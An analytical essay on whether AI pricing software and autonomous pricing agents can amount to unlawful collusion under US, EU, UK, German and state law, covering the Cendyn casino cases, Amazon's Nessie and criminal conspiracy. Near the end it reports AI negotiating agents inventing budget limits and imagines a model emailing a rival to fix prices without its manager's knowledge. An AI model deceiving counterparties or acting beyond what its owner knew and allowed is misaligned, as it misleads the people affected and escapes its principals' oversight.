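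Bea compared Cendyn to a market research firm that several hotels hire. If the research shows that guests like to sleep late, each hotel might charge extra for a late check-out, and the hotels would still be competing. This comparison works less well for software that recommends the price itself, because hotels with the same research still have to decide what to charge and may decide differently. Cendyn's customers could put the software on "autopilot", and Cendyn advertised that hotels accepted 90% of its recommendations.

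Hovenkamp calls the ruling wrong for roughly this reason. In his view, software that collects competitors' data and reports it back is an information exchange, and it becomes a price-fixing conspiracy when each subscriber commits to charging the recommended price. The Las Vegas hotels had not promised to follow the recommendations, so the criticism seems to rely on treating their 90% acceptance rate as a commitment. But a hotel could also accept 90% of the recommendations simply because they were good.

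Bea's ruling has limits. He wrote that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared one hotel's confidential information with the others. Hotels that agreed with each other to follow the recommendations could still be liable, even though each was free to reject them. The court also did not decide whether a firm restrains trade if it independently gives a third party binding control over its prices.

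The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Says No Dice To AI Casino Hotel Pricing Antitrust Rehearing*, 2025), and the Supreme Court declined to review it on 20 April 2026 (Perlman, *Justices Won't Review Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Pricing Suit*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore stands, but the Supreme Court's refusal doesn't mean that the justices agreed with the ruling.

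The Atlantic City guests kept their hub-and-spoke claim. They alleged that each hotel continuously sent its current, non-public prices and occupancy to Cendyn's Rainmaker platform. The software analysed this alongside the same kind of data from competing hotels and uploaded a recommended price to each hotel's system several times a day. According to the guests, every hotel knew that the others were supplying the same data, and the hotels accepted the recommendations 90% of the time. A hotel could override a price, but allegedly only for "need and extreme circumstances", and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it did so.

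The district court had found no rim, meaning no agreement among the hotels. It reasoned that the hotels had adopted the software over 14 years and kept the final say over their prices, and that the guests had not alleged that the software pooled the hotels' data. The Third Circuit rejected each of these reasons. The relevant parallel conduct was the hotels' continued use of the software, so it mattered little when each had bought it. Their final say over prices did not rule out an agreement, because competitors who agree on prices have fixed them even if they sometimes charge something else. On pooled data, the two courts read the same complaint differently. *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners* (Kully and Kadoura, 2026) reports that the district judge accused the guests of hinting at the allegation without clearly making it. The appeals court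 found that allegation in the statement that the software processed each hotel's data "along with" its competitors' data.

The guests also had figures showing that the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8% between 2017 and 2019, while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. The Third Circuit thought this pattern especially suspicious for casino-hotels because a casino-hotel with an empty room loses the guest's gambling as well as the room charge. Falling occupancy should therefore have pushed the hotels to cut prices. Their failure to do so supported an inference of collusion, and the judges added that "we can think of no other explanation".

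The figures have other possible explanations. Hard Rock, one of the defendants, opened in Atlantic City only in 2018. A new hotel could take guests from the others, and if the combined revenue includes Hard Rock's, part of the 22% rise is just the extra hotel's revenue. US consumer prices rose by about 14% between 2019 and 2022, which would reduce the 25% price rise to roughly 9% in real terms. According to a footnote by the court, gambling fell from about 72% of casino-hotel revenue to about 55% in two years, while rooms rose from 11% to 19%. Higher room prices would cause some of this shift, but it also suggests that rooms were becoming more valuable in their own right. None of this shows that the hotels competed, and a court at this stage has to read the complaint in the guests' favour, but the figures alone do not come close to proving an agreement.

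The allegations about Cendyn's own conduct are harder to explain away. A former Cendyn executive had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition became fierce. The guests also alleged that Cendyn led discussions with industry managers, including some from the defendant hotels, on how to avoid price wars, which a market research firm would not normally do.

The Third Circuit borrowed an analogy from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission, to explain why software should make no difference. If a man named Bob is not allowed to collect confidential pricing strategies from every firm in a market and then tell each firm what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't allowed to either.

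The International Center for Law & Economics, which filed a brief supporting the hotels, had asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using Excel spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas. The court answered that the guests had alleged more than the use of the same formulas. Unlike a petrol station's spreadsheet, Rainmaker allegedly combined confidential data from competitors and returned it to them as prices. The guests alleged that each hotel could follow those prices with confidence that its competitors would not undercut it.

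The Third Circuit decided only that the complaint was plausible. It assumed the allegations were true, drew no conclusions about how the software works, and noted that the guests will face a heavier burden at the next stage. The case went back to the district court, and as of early December 2026 there appeared to be no later reported ruling. The guests still have to prove that Cendyn pooled the data, that the hotels knew this, and that the hotels had an understanding with each other.

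Lawyers disagree about whether the two appeals courts are in conflict. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, think the new ruling might lead to Supreme Court review. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) treats the rulings as largely compatible, because the Las Vegas guests had dropped their claim of an agreement among the hotels and had not alleged pooled data. Arnold & Porter also says that only the Atlantic City guests alleged real limits on overriding the software. This difference seems less important, because the Las Vegas guests also alleged that overriding a price required special permission, and in both cases the hotels had the final say.

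The first two differences probably explain the results, although the courts' attitudes also differ. Bea treated the software as an ordinary business tool, while the Third Circuit began with its potential for collusion. The courts also made different assumptions about whether Cendyn's software combined competitors' private data. Both assumptions can be true only if the software worked differently in the two cities, and nobody has yet had to prove either one.

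Kully and Kadoura describe an emerging consensus among district courts that complaints survive if they allege pooled confidential data and otherwise fail. In a 2023 ruling on RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, the judge said the "most persuasive evidence of horizontal agreement" was that each landlord handed over its private data knowing that competing landlords had to do the same. This resembles Interstate Circuit in that each landlord joined a scheme it knew the others had joined, and the scheme worked because they all took part.

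### The two firms with separate agents

In the two-firm example there is no shared vendor and no pooled data.

| | Las Vegas complaint | Atlantic City complaint, as the Third Circuit read it | Two-firm example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vendor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pooled confidential data | Not alleged | Alleged | None |
| Who sets the price | Hotel, usually following the software | Hotel, usually following the software | Each firm's own agent |
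| Basis for an agreement between competitors | Claim abandoned on appeal | Knowing participation in a common pricing scheme | Parallel prices only |
| Result | Dismissed | Allowed to proceed | Probably dismissed |

Each firm has a contract with its software supplier, but an ordinary licence would not count as a restraint under *Gibson*, so the plaintiff would have to show an agreement between the two sellers. Parallel conduct is easy to show because both prices rose to 20 and stayed there. Motive is just as easy to show, though any two sellers in this market would have the same one.

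Action against self-interest is more complicated, because it depends on what the rival would have done. If the rival's agent would have cut its price the next day, the firm profited by keeping its own price at 20. If the rival would have done nothing, the firm gave up almost 500 a day by not undercutting, which might look like keeping a promise if human managers had done it.

But language-model agents can pass up such profits without any promise, as some did in Lee's experiments, apparently because they did not try undercutting. Courts infer agreement from lost profits because they assume that sellers usually find and take profitable opportunities. That assumption is much weaker for a program that may have overlooked one.

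Agents that punish price cuts come closest to what economists mean by collusion, but their high prices are easy to explain as self-interest. The high prices of passive agents are harder to explain that way, even though those agents may not be enforcing anything.

There is almost no evidence of a traditional conspiracy. The managers never met or exchanged data, and neither knew that the other had adopted an agent. No vendor urged them to avoid price wars. A plaintiff could point out that the price doubled after both firms changed how they set prices. A sudden break with past practice was among the facts alleged in Atlantic City. But unlike the unprecedented changes in the *Twombly* example, this change has a discernible reason other than agreement, since each firm bought new software to make more money. If they bought it months apart, the inference of agreement is even weaker.

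The plaintiff might also argue that one agent invited the other to collude by raising its price from 12 to 20 and waiting. *Interstate Circuit* gives this argument only limited support, because the letter in that case contained a plan and a request for acceptance, and each distributor could see that its competitors had received the same request. A rival can follow a higher posted price without accepting a proposal. The Third Circuit acknowledges that firms in a concentrated market may raise prices above the competitive level without any overt joint action.

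Evidence that the managers later worked out what was happening would probably not help much to prove an agreement. A manager who knows that the rival also uses an agent, sees both prices settle at 20 and keeps the software running is engaging in a fairly pure form of conscious parallelism. Bea wrote that even if every hotel had known its competitors used Cendyn's software, its decision to adopt the software too would not have been enough without evidence of an agreement.

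If a judge allowed the case to proceed anyway, perhaps because high prices from AI agents looked suspicious, the plaintiff could examine the agents' instructions and logs. In the example described, these records would show two programs independently responding to public prices. This would support the firms' defence, because at summary judgment the plaintiff needs evidence that tends to rule out independent action. Complete logs could also show that the agents never communicated, whereas in an ordinary cartel case records of a conversation may be missing.

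Small changes to the facts could change the result. If the two managers had agreed over lunch to use agents that avoid price wars, there would be a common scheme, and the software would only carry it out. If both agents ran on one company's model, the spreadsheet argument would still help the firms as long as that company kept their data apart. It would help them much less if the company used one firm's confidential costs or planned prices to advise the other and both firms knew this. If a company offered an agent as a service and had binding control over both firms' prices, the case would raise the question that *Gibson* left open.

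A plaintiff might also rely on the Third Circuit's more general remarks. The court wrote that AI software can let competitors coordinate prices and share information "without ever communicating with each other", which seems similar to the two-firm example. Kully and Kadoura expect that judges who share this scepticism would allow more complaints to proceed. But the facts in Atlantic City included a common vendor and an alleged exchange of private data. The court also agreed that existing antitrust law may not be fully equipped for future technology, so its remarks are hard to read as a rule for agents with separate suppliers and no shared data.

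May (2026) reports in *Fully automated collusion out of US antitrust laws' reach, Utah enforcer says* that Matthew Michaloski, an assistant attorney general in Utah, took a similar view at an American Bar Association meeting in March 2026. Michaloski called fully autonomous tacit collusion a "tricky one to do anything with" under the Sherman Act or its state equivalents, which is more cautious than the headline. But he said competitors who agree to use the same price-aligning algorithm can expect a formal demand for information or worse. He did not know how close fully autonomous collusion was, and suggested that there might be a good opportunity to legislate once people could credibly observe it in real markets.

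## Competition rules that require less than an agreement

The Sherman Act would probably not apply to the two firms charging 20, because nobody could prove an agreement between them. Several other competition rules require something easier to prove than an agreement, or require no finding of wrongdoing.

| Rule | What replaces agreement | Does it reach the two-firm example? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act (US) | An anticompetitive purpose, or no legitimate reason for the conduct | Probably not at first, arguably later |
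| Article 101 (EU) | Contact that knowingly reduces uncertainty between rivals | No |
| Article 102 (EU) | Joint dominance and an abuse of it | Dominance perhaps, abuse doubtful |
| AB 325 (California) | Still conspiracy or coercion, but easier to allege | Probably not |
| Rent-setting law (New York) | Knowing or reckless use of coordinating software | No, though it might reach landlords in the same position |
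| Market investigations (UK, Germany) | Harm to competition | Yes, but without fines |

### Section 5 of the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans "unfair methods of competition", which Congress did not define. Only the FTC can enforce it, so overcharged buyers can't sue under it. Courts accept that it covers some conduct that the Sherman Act does not. The main decision on how far it applies to pricing without an agreement is the Second Circuit's 1984 ruling in Ethyl.

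Four companies made the lead compounds that stopped petrol engines from knocking. The FTC objected to three of their practices. Some of the companies quoted a single price that included delivery, which made prices easy to compare. Some promised each customer the best price given to anyone, which made a selective discount expensive. They also gave customers advance notice of price increases, which gave rivals time to follow. The FTC (1983) rejected the companies' argument that such conduct was lawful without an agreement.

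The Second Circuit set aside the FTC's order but did not require proof of an agreement. It held that without even a tacit agreement, the FTC must show "at least some indicia of oppressiveness", such as evidence of an anticompetitive purpose or the absence of an independent legitimate reason for the conduct. The FTC had shown neither. Ethyl had adopted the practices before it had any rivals to coordinate with, and customers had their own reasons for liking them. The companies also still competed. Quimbee's *Ethyl Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission* describes how the two smaller producers offered discounts and the two larger ones responded with free services and flexible billing.

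The FTC is now relying on the same test against Amazon. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), Amazon found in the early 2010s that other online shops' software often matched its prices even when Amazon raised them. It then built an algorithm, code-named Project Nessie, to predict whether the cheapest competing shop would follow a price increase on a particular product. Where that seemed likely, Amazon raised its price and kept it there if the other shop followed.

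Sometimes the other shop was slow to follow, or never did, leaving Amazon with the higher price. The FTC alleges that Amazon accepted this risk if others followed at least 20% of the time. If 20% was the break-even point, Amazon must have expected a successful increase to earn about four times what a failed one cost. By Amazon's calculations, as the FTC reports them, Nessie brought in more than $1 billion of extra profit from 2016 to 2018. In 2015 it reduced Amazon's sales revenue but added $363 million to profit.

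This is very close to Schwartz's Gullible Agent scenario, in which one seller leads a rival's price-copying software upwards.

Amazon describes Nessie differently. In Search Engine Land's *Amazon's 'secret ad pricing scheme' revealed in previously redacted documents*, Amazon spokesman Tim Doyle says that the tool was meant to stop price matching from making prices unsustainably low, and that Amazon scrapped it because it didn't work as intended. Price matching can produce strange results, though in the case of the $23 million biology book it pushed the price up. But the FTC alleges that Amazon used Nessie on products it was already selling at a profit, and turned it off during the holidays and its Prime Day sale because of "increased media focus and customer traffic". If the FTC can prove both claims, Amazon's explanation will be hard to believe.

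Amazon asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it had only set its own prices and that other firms' uncoordinated responses could not make this unlawful. Amazon (2024) also argued that no court had ever been the first to declare conduct unfair under Section 5 when the Sherman Act allowed it, and that Congress had left such judgments to the FTC's own tribunal. Judge John Chun rejected these arguments in the *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024). He applied the test from Ethyl and held that the FTC had alleged enough evidence of anticompetitive purpose, because Amazon had allegedly aimed its increases at products whose other sellers would match them. Amazon had paused Nessie in 2019, but this did not matter because the company had allegedly switched it on and off at least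 eight times and an executive asked about reviving it in 2022.

The think tank ITIF (2024) objects that Chun treated intent as sufficient when Ethyl makes it only necessary, and that the conduct must also be objectively unfair or unreasonable. Ethyl's wording gives this objection some support, because the Second Circuit called its test a "minimum standard" and said that practices are not unfair unless they meet it, which leaves open whether meeting it is enough. If intent were enough, the rule could also cover a petrol station that raises its price because it expects the station across the road to follow. That station has much the same purpose as Amazon allegedly had, and hardly anyone thinks its conduct should be illegal. The FTC's better argument is probably that Amazon built a system whose only use was to find and exploit other sellers' copying software.

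No court has yet decided whether Nessie was unlawful. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reports that Chun will hear the case without a jury from 29 March 2027, and that the last replies on the pretrial motions are due on 23 December 2026. The parties had proposed the March date in place of 9 February, according to MLex's *US FTC, Amazon propose pushing back antitrust trial to March 2027*. The trial could be delayed again, as Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether to keep the March start after a California judge called the January start of another Amazon trial unrealistic.

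In the two-firm example, neither manager did what Amazon allegedly did. Both asked for profit, and neither chose software for its effect on the other firm. Each also had a legitimate reason to use an agent, because it saved staff time and responded quickly to changes in demand. When the managers switched the agents on, their conduct therefore met neither part of the Ethyl test.

A year later the answer is less clear. Suppose one manager runs a test, finds that the price of 20 pays only because the rival's agent follows it, and decides to change nothing. That manager now knows roughly what Amazon allegedly knew. The FTC could argue that the firm is keeping the price because of the coordination, and the firm would reply that charging the most profitable price is legitimate. The FTC would have a case, but I would not expect it to win easily.

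The test also favors a firm that never investigates why its price went up, because that firm leaves less evidence of purpose than one that does.

### Concerted practices in EU law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. In the 1972 Dyestuffs case, the Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination in which firms, without reaching an agreement, knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition.

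The dye makers raised their prices three times between 1964 and 1967, by the same percentages and at almost the same times. Before the last increase, one of them announced its plans at a meeting that most of the others attended. The Court accepted that a producer may change its prices freely and take its competitors' likely behaviour into account, but held that producers may not cooperate to remove uncertainty in advance about what each will do. In a later case about sugar producers, the Court said that firms may "adapt themselves intelligently" to what their competitors do or are expected to do, but may not have direct or indirect contact that influences a competitor's conduct or reveals their own plans.

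A concerted practice under EU competition law requires less than an agreement, because a single disclosure between competitors can be enough. Suppose managers from two competing firms meet once, one says that its firm's pricing agent will follow any price increase, and the other says nothing. Neither has promised anything. But in a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone operators, the EU Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough, and that a firm which stays in the market afterwards is presumed to have used what it learned.

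Without any such contact, an authority has only the prices as evidence, and the Wood Pulp judgment of 1993 shows that prices alone prove little. Pulp producers announced their prices to customers every quarter, often at about the same time and at nearly identical levels. The Court held that parallel conduct proves concertation only if concertation is the only plausible explanation. Its own economic experts found another explanation. Customers wanted the announcements so that they could plan their costs, and they passed the news on to other suppliers, so each producer soon knew what the others were charging. The Court annulled the Commission's finding that the producers had coordinated their announced prices.

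The two-firm example fails this test for the same reason, because tacit coordination is itself another plausible explanation for the price of 20.

An authority could try to treat the posted prices as indirect contact. In Wood Pulp, the Court said that announcing prices to customers did not by itself reduce a producer's uncertainty about what its competitors would do. The Commission has had more success with announcements that are of little use to customers. In 2016 it accepted commitments from 14 container shipping lines that had regularly published the size of intended price increases, without deciding whether they had broken the law. If an agent posted a price of 20 for a few seconds when nobody was buying, that would be more like the shipping lines' announcements. In the example, though, customers buy at the prices the agents post.

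Contact between competitors can also take place through software. Eturas, decided in 2016, concerned a booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies shared. Its administrator sent them a message through the system saying that online discounts would be capped at 3%, and then changed the software so that a larger discount took extra steps. The Court held that sending the message did not prove that an agency had read it. But an agency that knew about it could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless it publicly distanced itself, reported the matter to the authorities or, for example, regularly gave larger discounts. If one supplier told both firms in the example that its agents would no longer price below 18, and both kept using them, the firms would be at serious legal risk under Eturas. The ruling does not strengthen the case against them if they have separate suppliers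 and receive no such message.

Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm can't escape liability by blaming an algorithm, because the firm controls the algorithm much as it controls an employee. This rule determines who is responsible for a concerted practice, but there must still be contact for a concerted practice to exist.

### Collective dominance

Article 102 requires neither agreement nor contact. It bans the abuse of a dominant position "by one or more undertakings", so several independent firms can be dominant together. In 2000 the Court of Justice confirmed that firms can be jointly dominant without a contract or other legal link if the market's structure leads them to act as a single entity.

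The usual test comes from Airtours, a 2002 judgment in which the EU's General Court overturned the Commission's ban on a merger of British package-holiday companies. The test has three conditions, which closely follow the economics of tacit collusion.

- Each firm can see what the others are doing well enough to notice a departure from the common policy. The agents in the example see each other's prices directly.
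- There is a lasting deterrent against departing from it. With the daily discount factor at 0.95, a lasting price war that begins within 13 days is enough.
- Outsiders can't undo the result. In the example no other firm can enter, and customers will pay up to 20.

The deterrent condition is the one in doubt. The example meets it if the agents have learned to punish price cuts. If they are like most of the language models that Tran and Yu tested, they might not punish a price cut. The Commission could argue that the ability to respond is deterrent enough, because the court in Airtours did not insist on evidence of past price wars. But that ability would not deter a seller that knew its rival was passive.

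Even if the two firms are jointly dominant, Article 102 prohibits only abuse. Most abuse cases involve driving out competitors, and the two firms have none to drive out. Their price could still be an abuse if it is unfair. In United Brands, a 1978 case about bananas, the Court of Justice asked whether the gap between cost and price was excessive and, if so, whether the price was unfair in itself or in comparison with competing products. The Commission lost that point because it had not examined the company's costs properly.

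Authorities have brought few such cases since, mostly about medicines and copyright fees. They are reluctant partly because the competitive price is usually unknown, and partly because a high price tends to attract new sellers, which solves the problem without the authority having to regulate prices. Neither reason applies in the example, where the competitive price is known and nobody can enter. But a price of twice the cost is ordinary in many industries, and the best-known recent case, against the drug maker Aspen, concerned increases of several hundred per cent. A finding of abuse in the example is therefore possible but would be surprising.

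US law doesn't offer even this possibility. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington quotes the Supreme Court's view that charging monopoly prices is lawful and "an important element of the free-market system".

### New statutes in California and New York

California's AB 325 took effect in January 2026 and added two bans to the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law. A person may not use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and may not coerce someone else into adopting a price that such an algorithm recommends.

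*AB 325* defines a common pricing algorithm very broadly, as "any methodology" that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price. Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* notes that the bill does not distinguish between public and non-public data, so a competitor's posted price would count. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325* describes the target as a shared pricing algorithm. Two agents from different suppliers don't obviously share one, but two that run on the same language model might, as would two shops that both use the rule "match the cheapest rival".

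The definition has limited importance because using a common pricing algorithm is an offence only when there is also conspiracy or coercion. The two-firm example has no conspiracy. The ban on coercion concerns pressure to adopt a price that the common algorithm recommends. An agent that starts a price war after every discount arguably coerces its rival, but neither agent recommends anything to the other firm. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that the law may not cover anything that the Cartwright Act didn't already.

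An earlier draft, reproduced by LegiPlex, would have gone further by banning any pricing algorithm that used or was trained on non-public competitor data, without requiring proof of a conspiracy. That would have made claims like the one in Atlantic City much simpler, but it still would not have covered two agents that look only at posted prices.

AB 325's change to the rules on complaints may matter more. According to PolicyRisk's *AB 325*, a complaint under the Cartwright Act must make a conspiracy plausible but need not allege facts that rule out the possibility that each company acted on its own. This standard is easier to satisfy than the federal one from *Twombly*, and it applies to every Cartwright Act case, whether or not software is involved. But federal courts generally apply their own pleading rules, so the change probably matters most in California's state courts.

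A buyer suing the two firms in California could allege that both installed pricing agents and that the price then doubled and stayed there. A judge might find that plausible enough to allow discovery. But the new rule applies only to complaints. To get to trial, the buyer would still need evidence that tends to exclude independent action, and the agents' logs would contain no record of contact. California's Supreme Court imposed this evidence requirement in 2001, in a case that oil refiners won even though they had all subscribed to the same price-reporting service. So the two firms would face a longer and more expensive lawsuit, but would probably still win.

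New York took a different approach in a law that applies only to housing and has been in force since December 2025. It covers software that performs a "coordinating function", meaning that it collects rents or similar data from two or more landlords, processes the data and recommends rents or lease terms. A landlord who knowingly or with reckless disregard sets rents on the recommendation of such software breaks the law. The plaintiff need not prove that the landlords communicated with each other, because the statute treats the use of the software as the unlawful coordination.

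The two firms in the example sell products, so the law doesn't apply to them. But suppose they were landlords, each with an agent that read the other's advertised rents every morning, processed data about both landlords and suggested a rent. If reading a public listing counts as collecting data from a landlord, each agent seems to perform a coordinating function by itself. The mental element would then be easy to prove, since a landlord that tells its agent to watch a competitor's rents knows that the agent is doing so. On this reading, a landlord could break the law by using a program to do what any landlord may do by browsing the listings. A landlord could answer that the law applies only to software acting on behalf of several landlords or between them, and that its agent works for nobody else. This narrower reading is more natural, because the legislature was responding to shared services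 such as RealPage.

### Remedies without a breach

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can change how a market works without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In a market investigation under the Enterprise Act 2002, it asks whether any feature of a market, such as its structure or the conduct of sellers, prevents, restricts or distorts competition. If it finds one that does, it can order any reasonable and practicable remedy, including the sale of part of a business.

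British authorities have already used this power against tacit coordination. In January 2014 the Competition Commission, one of the CMA's predecessors, concluded that the structure and conduct of the British cement market made it easier for the largest producers to coordinate. It did not need to find an agreement. It ordered Lafarge Tarmac to sell a cement plant to create a new competitor. It also delayed the publication of industry sales data and banned the general letters in which producers announced price increases to all their customers, to make it harder for producers to monitor each other.

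The two-firm example fits this test better than any of the others. The price is twice the competitive level because there are two sellers, prices are visible, and the agents respond to each other. The CMA would not need to know whether the agents punish price cuts or just do not try them until it had to choose a remedy.

Choosing a remedy would be difficult. Hiding prices from the agents would also hide them from customers. The CMA could instead allow prices to change only once a fortnight, which would be just slow enough to make undercutting profitable. But firms punish undercutting by cutting their own prices, so the rule would work by forbidding a firm to lower its price in response to a cheaper rival. It would also stop both firms from adjusting to changes in cost. Splitting up one of the firms might do less damage, but with a discount factor of 0.95 and daily responses, even 20 sellers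 could sustain the coordinated price.

Market investigations are also slow. The CMA normally has 18 months, which it can extend by six, while a firm can replace its pricing software in an afternoon. The investigations result in no fines, and the buyers who paid 20 get nothing back. That seems fair if nobody did anything wrong, but it gives firms little reason to avoid coordination before an investigation begins.

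In a 2018 working paper on pricing algorithms, the CMA judged that competitors using the same supplier's algorithm posed a more immediate risk than separate agents. The paper predates the experiments with language models and the German petrol study.

Germany gave its competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, a similar power in November 2023. Under section 32f of the German competition act, it can act after a sector inquiry if it finds a significant and continuing disruption of competition. The statute lists uniform or coordinated behaviour as a possible sign of such a disruption, so the two firms' matching prices would be relevant even if they were lawful. The authority can then order firms to change their contracts or give access to data, for example, and in extreme cases it can make a dominant firm sell assets. It may use section 32f only if its ordinary powers seem unlikely to solve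 the problem, a condition that would be easy to meet for two agents that never communicated.

The European Commission has no such power, although it considered asking for one. In 2020 it consulted on a "new competition tool" for markets where competition was failing without any breach of the rules. Its examples included concentrated markets in which algorithms made prices more transparent and tacit collusion more likely. Later that year it dropped the general tool and instead proposed the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms and would not apply to two ordinary sellers that each use a pricing agent.

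## Criminal conspiracy, and whose intent counts when an agent acts

Price fixing is a crime in the United States as well as a civil wrong, and an individual who takes part can go to prison for up to ten years. US and English law also punish people for agreeing to commit other crimes, even if they never go through with them. The prosecutor must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, usually including a guilty state of mind.

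### What a prosecutor must prove

Every US federal conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two persons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Conspiracy Law* (2020) explains. The general conspiracy statute also requires an overt act, which is a step towards carrying out the plan. Any conspirator can take this step, and it can be legal, such as renting a van. The Sherman Act doesn't require an overt act, so competitors commit the crime as soon as they agree on a price. A conspirator must generally join the agreement knowingly and specifically intend the crime to take place, according to the online journal Just Security.

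The American Law Institute drafted the Model Penal Code as a template, and many states have used it for their own laws. To commit conspiracy under the Code, a person must agree with another "with the purpose of promoting or facilitating" a crime (Open Casebook, *Model Penal Code sec. 5.03*). The Code also requires an overt act, except for the most serious felonies.

England's *Criminal Law Act 1977* covers an agreement on a course of conduct that will necessarily involve an offence if the parties carry it out as they intend. It requires no overt act.

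With narrow exceptions, these laws apply only if the parties agree to do something criminal. In the two-firm example, charging 20 is legal, and the crime under the Sherman Act is agreeing to charge it. Similarly, an individual commits the UK's cartel offence by agreeing with someone else to fix prices. So a prosecutor who can't prove an agreement under competition law gains nothing by charging conspiracy instead.

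### One guilty mind or two

Federal courts follow a bilateral rule, which requires at least two people to actually agree. If a manager proposes a cartel to a rival who is secretly working with the FBI and only pretends to accept, the two have not formed a federal conspiracy. The usual justification is that conspiracy law exists because groups are more dangerous than individuals, and the manager alone is not a group.

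Under the Model Penal Code's unilateral approach, liability depends on what the defendant did and intended. A manager who believes there is an agreement can be guilty even if the other person was pretending. The reasoning is that this manager is just as blameworthy as one whose partner was sincere.

English law is closer to the bilateral rule. Even where the planned offence requires no guilty knowledge, the defendant and at least one other party must intend or know the facts that make the conduct an offence.

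The difference between these rules matters when one of the parties is a program. In *Can Machines Commit Crimes Under U.S. Antitrust Laws?*, Asil and Wollmann (2024) imagine a manager who hands pricing to a language model that can send email. Perhaps without the manager's knowledge, the model emails a competing firm's manager to propose that both firms raise prices by 20% the next day, and the competitor agrees.

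The competitor could be guilty under the unilateral rule for knowingly making what looked like a deal, but a court would have to accept that a program counts as the "other person" in the Code's definition. The competitor might not be guilty under the bilateral rule, unless the program's offer counts as an agreement by the firm that uses it.

Asil and Wollmann argue that it should count, because otherwise firms could delegate their cartels to software and keep the profits. They also point to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, adopted by 49 states, under which two programs can form a binding contract that no human has reviewed. This analogy is weaker than it looks, because courts in contract cases mostly consider how a party's words would appear to the other side, so that people can rely on them. Gervais and Nay (2026) point out in *The Phantom Agent* that criminal courts, by contrast,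 consider intent to decide who deserves punishment.

The choice of rule makes no difference in the two-firm example, because even the unilateral rule requires one person who thinks they have agreed to something, and neither manager thinks that.

### Silent agreements between people

Criminal law has never required the parties to put their agreement into words. According to the Congressional Research Service, prosecutors may prove an agreement with circumstantial evidence, such as defendants appearing together at negotiations or acting in ways that suggest a common plan. Merely associating with criminals is not enough to prove one.

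Tort law decides when one person must compensate another. Under it, people who act in concert can all be liable for the harm that one of them causes, and their agreement can be implied by their conduct. The American Law Institute's restatement of tort law illustrates this with two drivers. One tries to overtake, and the other speeds up to prevent it. They race side by side for a mile until the overtaking car hits a third car, and both drivers are liable.

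Courts have decided real cases the same way. In *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a verdict against two men who had raced on a public road, although one had stopped about 35 feet short of the collision.

The drivers in the illustration coordinate much as the pricing agents do, without exchanging a word. The fact that each wanted to beat the other does not help their defense. But racing on a public road is wrongful even without an agreement, while charging 20 is not. Both drivers also know they are racing. If two self-driving cars sped up in response to each other while their owners slept in the back, the cars might move exactly as the drivers' cars did, but neither owner would have joined a race.

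The main obstacle to a conspiracy charge is therefore the lack of a person who agreed, rather than the agents' silence. If the two pricing agents had emailed each other and settled on 20 without either manager knowing, the prosecutor would have a written record of the deal but still no person who had agreed to it.

Gervais and Nay simulated 100 negotiations between two AI agents over a software licence, and all of them ended in agreement. The agents made up budget limits and cost constraints.

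### From the agent to its owner

A prosecutor doesn't have to prove that a program is guilty if a person or company behind it is. The table below applies six ways of finding a guilty person or company to three versions of the two-firm example. In all three, the agents coordinate only through posted prices. The owner of one firm hoped for this in one version, learned of it later and left the agent running in another, and never knew in the third.

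| Route | Hoped for it | Learned of it and left it running | Never knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Yes | Possibly, from then on | No |
| Knowledge | Only that it might happen | Yes | No |
| Recklessness | Probably, but not enough for price fixing | Probably, but not enough for price fixing | Only if the owner recognised the risk, and not enough for price fixing |
| Wilful blindness | Not needed | Not needed | Only if the owner deliberately avoided finding out |
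| Innocent agent | Treats the program's acts as the owner's | Treats them as the owner's from then on | No |
| Corporate liability | Firm shares the owner's state of mind | Firm shares the owner's state of mind | Only if employees knew |
| *Agreement with the other firm* | *No* | *No* | *No* |

The last row is decisive because these routes can connect a state of mind to an owner or a firm, but they can't create an agreement between two firms.

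If an owner tells a colleague that the new agent should teach the rival to stop discounting, that is good evidence of purpose. But the owner wants the rival to respond to a price, which is lawful, and hoping that a rival will cooperate is different from agreeing with the rival to do so, even if both owners separately hope for the same thing.

A prosecutor would have a better case if both owners bought agents in order to coordinate and each knew that the other had done so. The owners would then be more like the two drivers, and a jury might infer a silent understanding. The defence would answer that a pricing agent was worth buying whatever the other firm did, and the prosecutor would find it hard to rule that out beyond reasonable doubt.

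**Knowledge.** *Federal criminal conspiracy*, a survey of the law, notes that "mere knowledge" of a conspiracy without cooperation doesn't make someone a member. An owner who learns that the agents are coordinating and leaves them running is more than a bystander, since one of the agents sets that owner's prices. But the agents in this example engage only in conscious parallelism, so there is no conspiracy for the owner to know about.

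The answer could change if the owner found emails in the logs showing that the two agents had fixed the price. An owner who then kept the agent running would arguably be adopting the deal. But under the bilateral rule, somebody at the other firm would have to adopt it too, so the owner might still not be guilty of conspiracy.

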